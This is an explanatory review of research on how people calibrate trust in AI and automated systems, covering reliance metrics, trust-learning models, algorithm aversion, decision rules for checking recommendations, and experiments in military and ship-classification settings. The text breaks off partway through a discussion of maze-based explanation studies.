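# How People Calibrate Trust in AI Teammates and Detect Malfunction or Manipulation Under Time Pressure

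## What it means to trust an AI the right amount

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI system, or reliance on it, matches the system's actual reliability. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers applied it to equipment such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Others have since applied it to AI that helps with medical diagnosis, law enforcement and investment, and most recently to large language models. In all of these settings, a person can err by following a system that has failed or by overruling one that works. A deadline makes both mistakes harder to avoid, because someone with a few seconds to act often can't check the output and must rely on a general sense of how trustworthy the system is.

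Both mistakes are older than modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their potential benefit. Lee and See (2004) used both cases to introduce *Trust in automation*, a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

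### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. They connected the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, while another may distrust it but rely on it anyway because they are too busy with other work. A deadline can therefore change reliance without changing trust, so what people do under pressure is weak evidence of what they believe.

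Trusting an AI the right amount involves calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in Lee and See's narrow sense, means that the level of trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; when it is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver might trust a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway, trust its reading of temporary road signs much less, and trust neither once snow covers the road. Experience teaches people roughly how much to trust a system on average, but that level of trust can still be badly wrong at the moment the system fails.

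In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Most researchers who study AI now say over-reliance and under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the operator's performance, and they argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. In their account, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored the base rate, meaning how often the fault occurs. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of normal checks. There will be roughly 50 false alarms for every real one, so it is fairly sensible for an operator to start ignoring such a badly set alarm.

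Automation bias and complacency are closely related to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false alert, or overlook a failing one because no alert sounded. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failure risk warrants. Researchers typically treated the two as separate subjects until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed them together and explained both through attention. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It is therefore poorly described as laziness, because someone who looks away from a dependable system to deal with something urgent may be using their attention well until the system fails.

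How much of this vocabulary fits depends on the AI's role. An AI decision aid makes recommendations and a person decides, as when software marks a suspicious spot on a scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. An AI teammate has its own role in a shared task and acts without approval of each step, as an uncrewed aircraft does when it searches its own sector. A person using an aid has a set point at which to accept or reject its recommendation, but a person working with a teammate may not, and must first notice that there is something to decide.

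The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert report written with military teams in mind, accepted reliance as a sensible measure for AI with a narrow, well-defined job. For teams, it also called for trust that develops over many interactions and shows in cooperation, where members give up some individual benefit for the common goal. The report noted that a failing AI teammate can be hard to spot. An AI may act on a wider range of information than its human partner has, so it can look wrong because it is better informed.

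### Four outcomes and one worked example

When an AI advises a person on decisions whose answers someone can check, the AI is either right or wrong, and the person either follows or rejects its advice. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an invented case of 100 decisions, 80 of which the AI gets right.

| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80)** | Correct reliance: 72 | Under-reliance: 8 |
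| **AI wrong (20)** | Over-reliance: 14 | Correct rejection: 6, of which the person corrects 3 |

The person finishes with 72 + 3 = 75 correct answers, while the AI alone would have had 80. Human review lowered the score because the reviewer rejected 8 correct recommendations and fixed only 3 wrong ones.

The person's whole shortfall against the AI alone comes from rejecting recommendations, since following every one without reading it would have scored 80. The reliance percentages can make the person look far too trusting instead. Over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows, is 14 out of 20, or 70%, while under-reliance, the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects, is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

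A person who notices an error may also be unable to fix it. The person rejected 6 wrong outputs but found the right answer for only 3 of them. Had they fixed all 6, the total would have been 78, still below the AI's. The National Academies cited a related finding that calibrating trust brings no benefit when a person and an AI tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because rejecting the AI only replaces its mistake with the person's own. A score on a single task also leaves out the benefit of freeing the person for something more important, which the committee noted can make it sensible to rely on an AI that does the task worse than the person would.

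### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to follow

The percentages above mix two things: how well the person tells right outputs from wrong ones, and how willing they are to follow the AI at all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, pulls them apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, set out how it applies to advice. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the person follows, here 72/80 = 0.90. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person follows, here 14/20 = 0.70. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Then

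d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × [1.28 + 0.52] = −0.90

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, or how well a person tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero when the person follows both equally often, and it grows as the gap between the two rates widens. The second, c, measures response bias. It is negative when the person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and positive when they tend to reject it. The person in the example is poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones and tends to accept both.

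Making such a person more sceptical does not by itself change d′, only c. If d′ stays at 0.76 and c moves to zero, they follow only about 7 of the 20 wrong outputs, half as many as before, but also only about 52 of the 80 right ones. If they still repair half of the errors they reject, they end up with about 58 correct answers instead of 75. This person can't score noticeably above 80 at any value of c, because with discrimination this poor the best policy is to follow almost everything. To match the AI's 80 correct answers while still following 72 right outputs, they could follow at most 4 wrong ones, which requires a d′ of about 2.1.

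All of this treats every error as equally bad. If following one wrong output can destroy an aircraft and rejecting a right one wastes a minute, the sceptic with 58 correct answers may well be the better operator.

The people in Berger and colleagues' data erred in the other direction. The team reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, where the AI was right 77% of the time. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which again indicates poor discrimination, but this time with a reluctance to follow. The balance varied considerably between datasets, and the reanalysis did not test how deadlines affect it. Still, the results are evidence against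 the common assumption that people simply do what the machine tells them.

### Why measures of calibration disagree

Questionnaires are the oldest way to measure trust, and the least suited to measuring calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, points out that much research still uses one overall trust rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with what the system can do. A rating of six out of seven can be too high for one system and too low for another. Ratings can also suggest the opposite of how people behave. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores.

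Counting what people do avoids that problem but has others. The simplest count is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's, which is 86% in the worked example. Someone who followed all 80 correct outputs and 6 of the wrong ones would also agree 86% of the time. If they corrected half of the other 14 errors, they would get 87 answers right, compared with 75 in the example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 8 used agreement rates and 16 used plain accuracy. Neither measure shows whether people followed the AI when they should have.

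Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a change in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI designed around hypotheses that the person assesses. Participants were about equally accurate with both, but the recommendations led them to decide on less evidence, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

A person may also match the AI without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that if someone's first answer already agrees with the advice, the experimenter cannot infer reliance from the final one. Excluding such cases can change the results substantially. Suppose that in the worked example the person had already reached the AI's answer in 60 of the 72 right cases they followed, and in 8 of the 14 wrong ones. That leaves 20 right outputs that the person initially disagreed with, of which they adopted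 12, and 12 wrong ones, of which they adopted 6. The rates become 60% and 50%, and d′ falls from 0.76 to 0.25, even though the final answers are the same.

Raees and Papangelis found that in 20 of their 22 experiments, people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Researchers still classify the results differently. If someone starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and stays wrong, the traditional scheme counts this as over-reliance. A newer scheme leaves the case out because the advice didn't change the answer. It counts only how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. The newer scheme is cleaner, but it requires people to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, which few would have time to do in an emergency.

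Another approach measures how much reward a team loses through misplaced reliance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, subtract the reward the team earned over a series of decisions from the reward the best possible choices would have earned. A gap of zero means perfect calibration. With one point per correct answer, the person in the example has a gap of 100 − 75 = 25. Somebody who followed the AI blindly would have a gap of 20 and so count as better calibrated, even with no ability to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. The gap is a fair measure of the team's results, but an odd way to judge the person's trust. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, partly address this problem by separating the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss due to failing to tell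 when to follow it. They judge both against what a rational decision-maker would earn on the same task.

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, yet researchers measure them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the AI is and recording how much people rely on it. Henrique and Santos acknowledge doing this, on the grounds that nobody has a definite measure of trust itself. But an experiment that uses reliance to measure both concepts can't show when they differ. It can't identify, for example, an operator who trusts the system but has no time to use it.

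Benk and Sokol also doubt that calibration is the right goal in many settings where researchers now apply it. It assumes that someone knows which outputs are correct, that this standard does not change, and that the aims and options are fixed. In their example, an AI correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the AI's answer, but the decision still went badly because distance was the wrong thing to ask about. A formal definition like Guo and colleagues' does not help here because it assumes the decision problem is already settled.

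Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Many equipment failures are well defined, such as a ship going off course. Their wider argument is stronger when the aim itself is disputed, for instance when a unit must weigh civilian safety against mission success. The complaint about measurement applies to both kinds of problem.

### Malfunction, gradual degradation and manipulation

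The signs a person can notice depend on why the AI's output is wrong. A sudden malfunction, such as a dead sensor, makes a previously reliable AI unreliable. That change is a sign of the malfunction, but a person whose trust reflects only the AI's long record will react to it too slowly. Sometimes an alarm or an absurd output makes the change obvious. A silent failure triggers no alarm and leaves the output looking normal, and the rarer such failures are, the easier they are to miss.

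Gradual degradation is also a malfunction, but it involves no sudden change. Each output resembles the one before, so comparing it with recent outputs doesn't reveal the problem, and the person needs an older baseline or an independent source. One cause is concept drift, in which conditions move away from those the AI was trained for while the software stays the same. On the *Royal Majesty*, a malfunction was followed by a day of gradual drift. An outside position check might have shown little in the first hour but would have shown a clear error many hours later.

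Manipulation differs from malfunction because an adversary chooses when it happens. Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). Malfunctions tend to show up in performance. An attacker can leave performance intact in every case except the one they want to exploit, so a spotless record is weak evidence that the system hasn't been manipulated. People then have to rely on clues about process and purpose, such as an input from an unexpected source or an action that makes no sense for the task but would benefit someone else.

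In Lee and See's account, automation has no intentions of its own, so trusting its purpose means trusting the people who designed it. A hijacked system no longer serves its designers' intentions but looks the same from the outside. Applying their framework to attackers is an inference they did not test, but it suggests why manipulation should be the hardest of these failures to catch by watching outputs alone. An attacker can choose a plausible answer, which a random fault would produce only by chance.

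## How people learn how reliable an AI is

People who work with an AI repeatedly can learn how much to trust it from its successes and failures. Psychologists describe this learning with simple formulas in which each result raises or lowers the person's estimate of the AI's reliability. They can also use the formulas to calculate how many results someone must see before noticing that an AI has become less reliable. In an emergency, there may not be time to see that many.

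### A rule for updating trust

The most widely used formula is the delta rule:

new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

Trust here is the person's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the AI's next output will be right. The outcome is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learning rate, α, sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. If trust is 0.95 and α is 0.05, a correct output raises trust to about 0.953 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.903. The wrong output changes trust more because it is more surprising.

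Suppose an AI has been right 95% of the time, so that a person's trust has settled at 0.95, and its reliability then falls to 70%. The person will switch to their own judgement when trust drops below 0.80. After n observed outcomes, trust will on average be

0.70 + 0.25 × (1 − α)ⁿ

which falls below 0.80 after about 18 outcomes if α is 0.05, and after about 5 if α is 0.2. If the person finds out whether the AI was right in only one case out of five, they need five times as many cases, or about 90 and 25. The AI will get roughly 27 of those 90 cases wrong.

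Faster learning also makes people overreact to chance errors. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single error lowers trust from 0.95 to 0.76, so the person would abandon an AI that is still working properly. With a rate of 0.05, it would take four errors in a row. No fixed learning rate lets someone notice a real decline quickly without also overreacting to bad luck.

### What people did in a ship classification task

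Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested whether people follow a rule like this by reanalysing three experiments in which 240 students identified ships on a display with help from an automated aid. For each ship, the students chose a classification, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. This estimate reflects their belief about the aid's reliability, which is a major part of trust but not all of it.

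The aid's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment, it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 decisions and 75% for the remaining 80. In the second, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions for some students and stayed at 75% for others. In the third, it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions, and then recovered.

The team compared eight models of how the students might have formed their estimates. One was a Bayesian model in which reliability never changes and every past result counts equally. Someone who learned this way would be very slow to notice a decline. After 100 results at 95% reliability, they would need about 150 more at 70% before their estimate fell below 80%. In three other models, people judge from remembered cases. In another, they keep an estimate until it seems clearly wrong and then change it suddenly. One model assumed no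 learning at all. The last two were the delta rule and a two-speed version of it, in which people track both a slow and a fast estimate. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

The two-speed rule fitted best overall in seven of the eight experimental conditions. Across conditions, the average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. In the worked example, the slow estimate alone would take 23 to 92 outcomes to fall below 0.80, and the fast one 2 to 8.

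Combining the two makes trust change abruptly. In the group that started with a 90% reliable aid, the average rates were 0.03 and 0.35, with a threshold of 0.31. If a person with those values had a trust of 0.95, two errors in a row would cut it to about 0.40, but a single correct output would then bring it back to about 0.90. This person would react strongly to a run of errors but quickly forget it, which is risky if the AI is failing intermittently.

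Students also differed from one another. For 83% of them, one of the models clearly fit best. Among those whose aid dropped from 90% to 70% reliability, the no-learning model fit best for 47%. Some of them may not have been trying, and a modest, temporary drop is hard to detect in noisy ratings. Even so, the drop was close to the one in the worked example, and the conditions for learning were favourable because the students had only one task and saw the correct answer every time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier operators may in effect pause their learning and rely on what they already believed.

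### Trust against self-confidence

The 0.80 threshold in the worked example represents the person's confidence in their own judgement. With a learning rate of 0.05, someone who expects to be right 90% of the time would switch after about 5 outcomes instead of 18. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time has no reason to switch, because the degraded AI is still better than they are.

The classic evidence comes from Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind his papers with the psychologist Neville Moray. In its four experiments, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose between manual and automatic control. Faults affected trust gradually over several trials, as the delta rule would suggest. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation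 in how people used the plant's three automatic controllers. The biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation, so two operators with the same experience of the plant could still rely on the controllers differently.

Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. This is sensible, but it means people collect the least evidence about the systems they trust most. Trusting an AI enough to check only one output in five puts an operator in the slow version of the worked example.

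### Whether failures count for more than successes

Researchers often say that people lose trust faster than they gain it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 participants rated their trust in a robot at an average of 65.3 out of 100 after reading a short document about it. Their average rating rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after the robot completed a delivery, then fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after it failed one.

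A bigger change in trust after a failure than after a success is weak evidence that people are especially sensitive to failure. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, the success closed 32% of the distance to full trust, and the failure closed 25% of the distance to zero. By the delta rule, these people learned slightly less from the failure. It changed their trust more because they were expecting a success. The calculation is rough because trust ratings aren't really probabilities and the robot also displayed a happy face after succeeding.

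*Learning to Trust* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it fitted separate learning rates to successes and failures. Its participants worked with an AI that stated its confidence, and the results suggest that failures don't always affect trust more than successes. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. In another condition the pattern reversed, with rates of 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. The paper's explanation is that people learn most from the results that reveal most about how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy.

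When people learn more from failures than from successes, their trust stays below the AI's actual reliability. If someone's learning rate is 1.5 times as high after failures as after successes, their trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time will settle at around 86%. They will be somewhat too sceptical in normal use, but their trust will have less far to fall when the AI gets worse. Frequent successes can still outweigh the larger effect of each failure. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which simulated the human team members too, each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success. At 90% reliability, the total trust lost was only 13% of the total gained.

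### Early and late errors

Under the delta rule, recent results count most. With a learning rate of 0.2, an error on the last of 14 outputs affects final trust about 18 times as much as an error on the first. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order on 364 people. Each person played a military operator or a social media moderator and saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was severe or mild.

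Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, a much smaller difference than the basic delta rule would predict. Severity mattered more at the end of the sequence, where trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one. The clear differences between individual conditions were all in the military role. The rule can't account for the effect of severity because it treats every error as a zero, whether the AI has mislabelled something trivial or nearly caused a death.

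Earlier studies disagree about whether early or late errors reduce trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one robot experiment in which late failures reduced trust the most and another in which severe early errors did. One possible reason is that, outside the laboratory, an early error can make a person stop using the system, so they never see the later successes that would have restored their trust. The image experiment could not have detected this effect because everyone in it saw all 14 classifications.

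### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people predicted how successful business school applicants would be. Before the main task, each person saw how well a statistical model did on 15 applicants, how well they did themselves, both or neither. They then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

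The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model's results and the human results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even this group was significantly less likely to choose the model than participants who had never seen it perform.

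Part of this is ordinary learning, since the model's forecasts in the first study were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and anyone who had expected better had good reason to trust it less. The aversion shows in how differently people treated the model and humans. People's own forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, but seeing those errors did not consistently reduce their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

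Later work suggests that algorithm aversion depends heavily on the situation. The original participants had to commit entirely to one forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, which is closer to how many decision aids work. A meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no*, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days and tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. An operator who overrules an AI after seeing it fail may therefore be averse to algorithms, or may have learned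 that this one is unreliable.

### Learning over weeks, and with poor feedback

Most of these experiments lasted less than a few hours. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies, each with three sessions, in which people rated companies' credit with advice from a more accurate AI. Over time, people's first estimates became more similar to the AI's advice. When their first estimate was far from the advice, people were more likely to revise it but moved a smaller share of the way. The researchers' summary in *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies) reports that accuracy rose over the sessions and that people who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors.

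Learning to think like the AI is useful while the AI works well. But a person's first estimate is a check on the AI only if it is independent, and someone who thinks like the AI is more likely to share its mistakes and so less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), an earlier conference paper by the same team (Lee, Woo and colleagues), found that a second source of information can limit this effect. The study followed 257 people through 30 ratings over about two months. After adjustment for differences between sessions, the gap between people's first estimates and the AI's advice shrank with each rating if they had no other guide, but widened if they could see the company's score from the previous year. Participants learned how they had done only after each set of ten ratings, so they couldn't tell which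 pieces of advice had been wrong. They chose to revise their estimates in only about a third of cases.

Feedback was poorer still in a chatbot testbed described in *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026). Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden observer sometimes altered the prompts to introduce flaws into its answers. The observer's assessment of each flaw lowered a trustworthiness score shown on the screen. At each of 144 steps, the software estimated the person's trust, mostly from whether they accepted the answer and partly from their ratings. Even so, in 16 of 25 cases, the trust estimate did not change after the observer degraded the output. Among non-experts doing the financial tasks, it rose slightly on average.

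Ding and colleagues say their results describe the software rather than users in general. The sample was tiny, the observer decided what counted as a degradation, and someone could notice a flaw but accept the answer anyway. The results still point to a weakness in the learning rule, which assumes people recognise an error when they see one. Someone who misses an error will count it as a success. If an AI's reliability falls to 70% but the person notices only half of its errors, it will seem right 85% of the time. Their trust will then settle at around 0.85, above the 0.80 threshold, however many outputs they see.

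Trust rose after five of the nine corrections in the testbed but fell after three, possibly because the correction exposed a flaw the person hadn't noticed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) proposes studying such reactions in two stages, first whether evidence changes a person's reported belief and then how far the belief moves if it does. A single average learning rate does not distinguish someone who learns slowly from someone who has not noticed anything.

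### Trust before any experience

A person who first uses an AI in an emergency has no results to learn from, so their starting estimate of its reliability matters most. Under the delta rule with learning rate α, that estimate keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n observed outcomes. After ten outcomes, its weight is still 60% if α is 0.05, and 11% if α is 0.2.

Telling people how reliable an aid has been seems to shift their starting estimate of its reliability, though they don't fully accept the figure. In the third ship experiment, the researchers told students that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. The average best-fitting starting estimates for its three groups ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.78 in the other two experiments, where students received no figure.

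People can trust a model more on its reputation than after seeing how it performs. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, participants who had seen no results knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model. They rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results.

A good reputation may also be a poor guide to how reliable an AI is on a particular task. The chatbot testbed used 0.925 as its system's starting trustworthiness, which was the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Participants' starting trust averaged 0.658, so the software classified all 15 as trusting the chatbot too little before they had seen any answers. But the benchmark did not measure performance on hiring, financial or legal work, so their caution may have been reasonable.

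Early trust may be a kind of faith, but this is less certain. In an influential 1996 pasteurisation study, Muir and Moray described trust as based first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with students in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

Even an accurate briefing describes the AI as it was when someone last tested it. If a sensor later fails or an attacker changes an input, the person still starts with the high trust that was justified before the change, and must notice enough errors to lower it.

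## How people decide whether to check a recommendation, and what high stakes change

Someone who knows roughly how often an AI is wrong still has to decide whether to accept or check each recommendation. Checks catch errors, but checking every recommendation would use up most of the time the AI saves. Decision theory offers a simple rule for when a check is worth making. People follow it in some respects, but they also skip checks that would take almost no effort.

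### The cost-of-checking rule

Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, q the chance that a check would fix the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of the check. Someone who accepts the output unchecked expects to lose p × L. Someone who checks it pays c and still suffers the loss if the output is wrong and the check doesn't fix it, so they expect to lose c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is the better choice when its expected loss is lower, which simplifies to

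p × q × L > c

Suppose an output has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would fix 60% of errors, and acting on an error would add 100 minutes of work. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, so it is worth making if it takes less than three minutes. A person is right to skip a ten-minute check, even though one output in 20 will be wrong.

It can be reasonable not to check an output that turns out to be wrong. In *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of human–robot interaction, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that a feeding had worked, but they would then miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the study treated people who chose not to call that time as overtrusting. Some may have been, but that depends on how likely a failure seemed by then and how much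 they minded missing the trip.

The simple rule assumes that checking never makes things worse, but people sometimes talk themselves out of a right answer. If r is the chance that a check replaces a right output with a wrong one, the value of the check before subtracting its cost is

L × [p × q − (1 − p) × r]

In the example, an r of 2% cuts the value of a check from 3 minutes to 1.1 minutes, and an r above about 3.2% makes checking harmful even if it takes no time. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the reviewer fixed 3 of 20 wrong outputs and rejected 8 of 80 right ones, so the part in brackets is 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.05, a net loss of five correct answers over the 100 decisions.

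### How people judge which outputs to doubt

A person rarely knows the chance that a particular output is wrong. They know something about the AI's record, and they look for signs that this output is better or worse than usual. One useful sign is whether it matches their own first impression. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong is

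(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

When the person and the AI agree, the chance that the AI is wrong is about 1.3%. With the same loss and the same chance of fixing an error, it is worth spending up to about ten minutes on a check after a disagreement and 47 seconds after an agreement. The AI is still probably right when they disagree, so the person has good reason to check its answer but not to overrule it straight away.

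How readily people give way in a disagreement depends on how sure they were at first. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators in two experiments. In each of 12 rounds, eight greyscale images flashed by for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

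When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67.3% in the second, which had 423. In the first, people who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Their confidence helped somewhat, because people were less likely to abandon a correct answer. But the robot still lowered accuracy considerably. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, and when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time.

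Skill had a much weaker effect in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Each extra correct answer in five practice rounds lowered the chance of switching after AI advice by only about one percentage point. The average participant got 2.65 of the five right, barely better than guessing, so most had little reason to insist on their own answer.

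Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's prior knowledge of AI. After adjustment for other factors, the chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The pattern fits that account, but switching includes following good advice as well as bad. People with the most knowledge and experience may switch less because they are better at spotting errors or because they are more stubborn.

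People also take cues from what they hear about how thoroughly the AI has been tested. In the nine-country experiment, people were slightly more likely to switch if the researchers said the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" than if they said it was still in testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. The comparison group switched about equally often either way.

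The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the answer themselves, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common.

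Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, but that figure probably overstates their resistance. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total for easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change.

An AI can also state how confident it is. If it is right 95% of the time when it says it is 95% sure, the person can use 5% as the chance of error. If it is right only 80% of those times, a check in the worked example is worth 12 minutes, but someone who believes the stated figure will spend no more than three. People don't always accept such figures. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study in which people classified film reviews with an AI's help. Seeing confidence scores or highlighted keywords could lower their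 trust when the model's logic seemed unintuitive. They were judging whether the AI's reasoning resembled their own rather than whether its answers were right.

Irlenbusch warns that fluent language and humanlike behaviour can also make an AI seem more competent without any evidence that its outputs are more reliable. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, when a machine's random advice contradicted people's answers, they followed it about two-thirds of the time however it was delivered, and slightly more often when the machine talked. They reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

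### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help by making an output easier to check, but in earlier experiments explanations generally did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is because checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. For example, to check an AI's reasons for an answer about a passage, a person still has to read the passage.

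They tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

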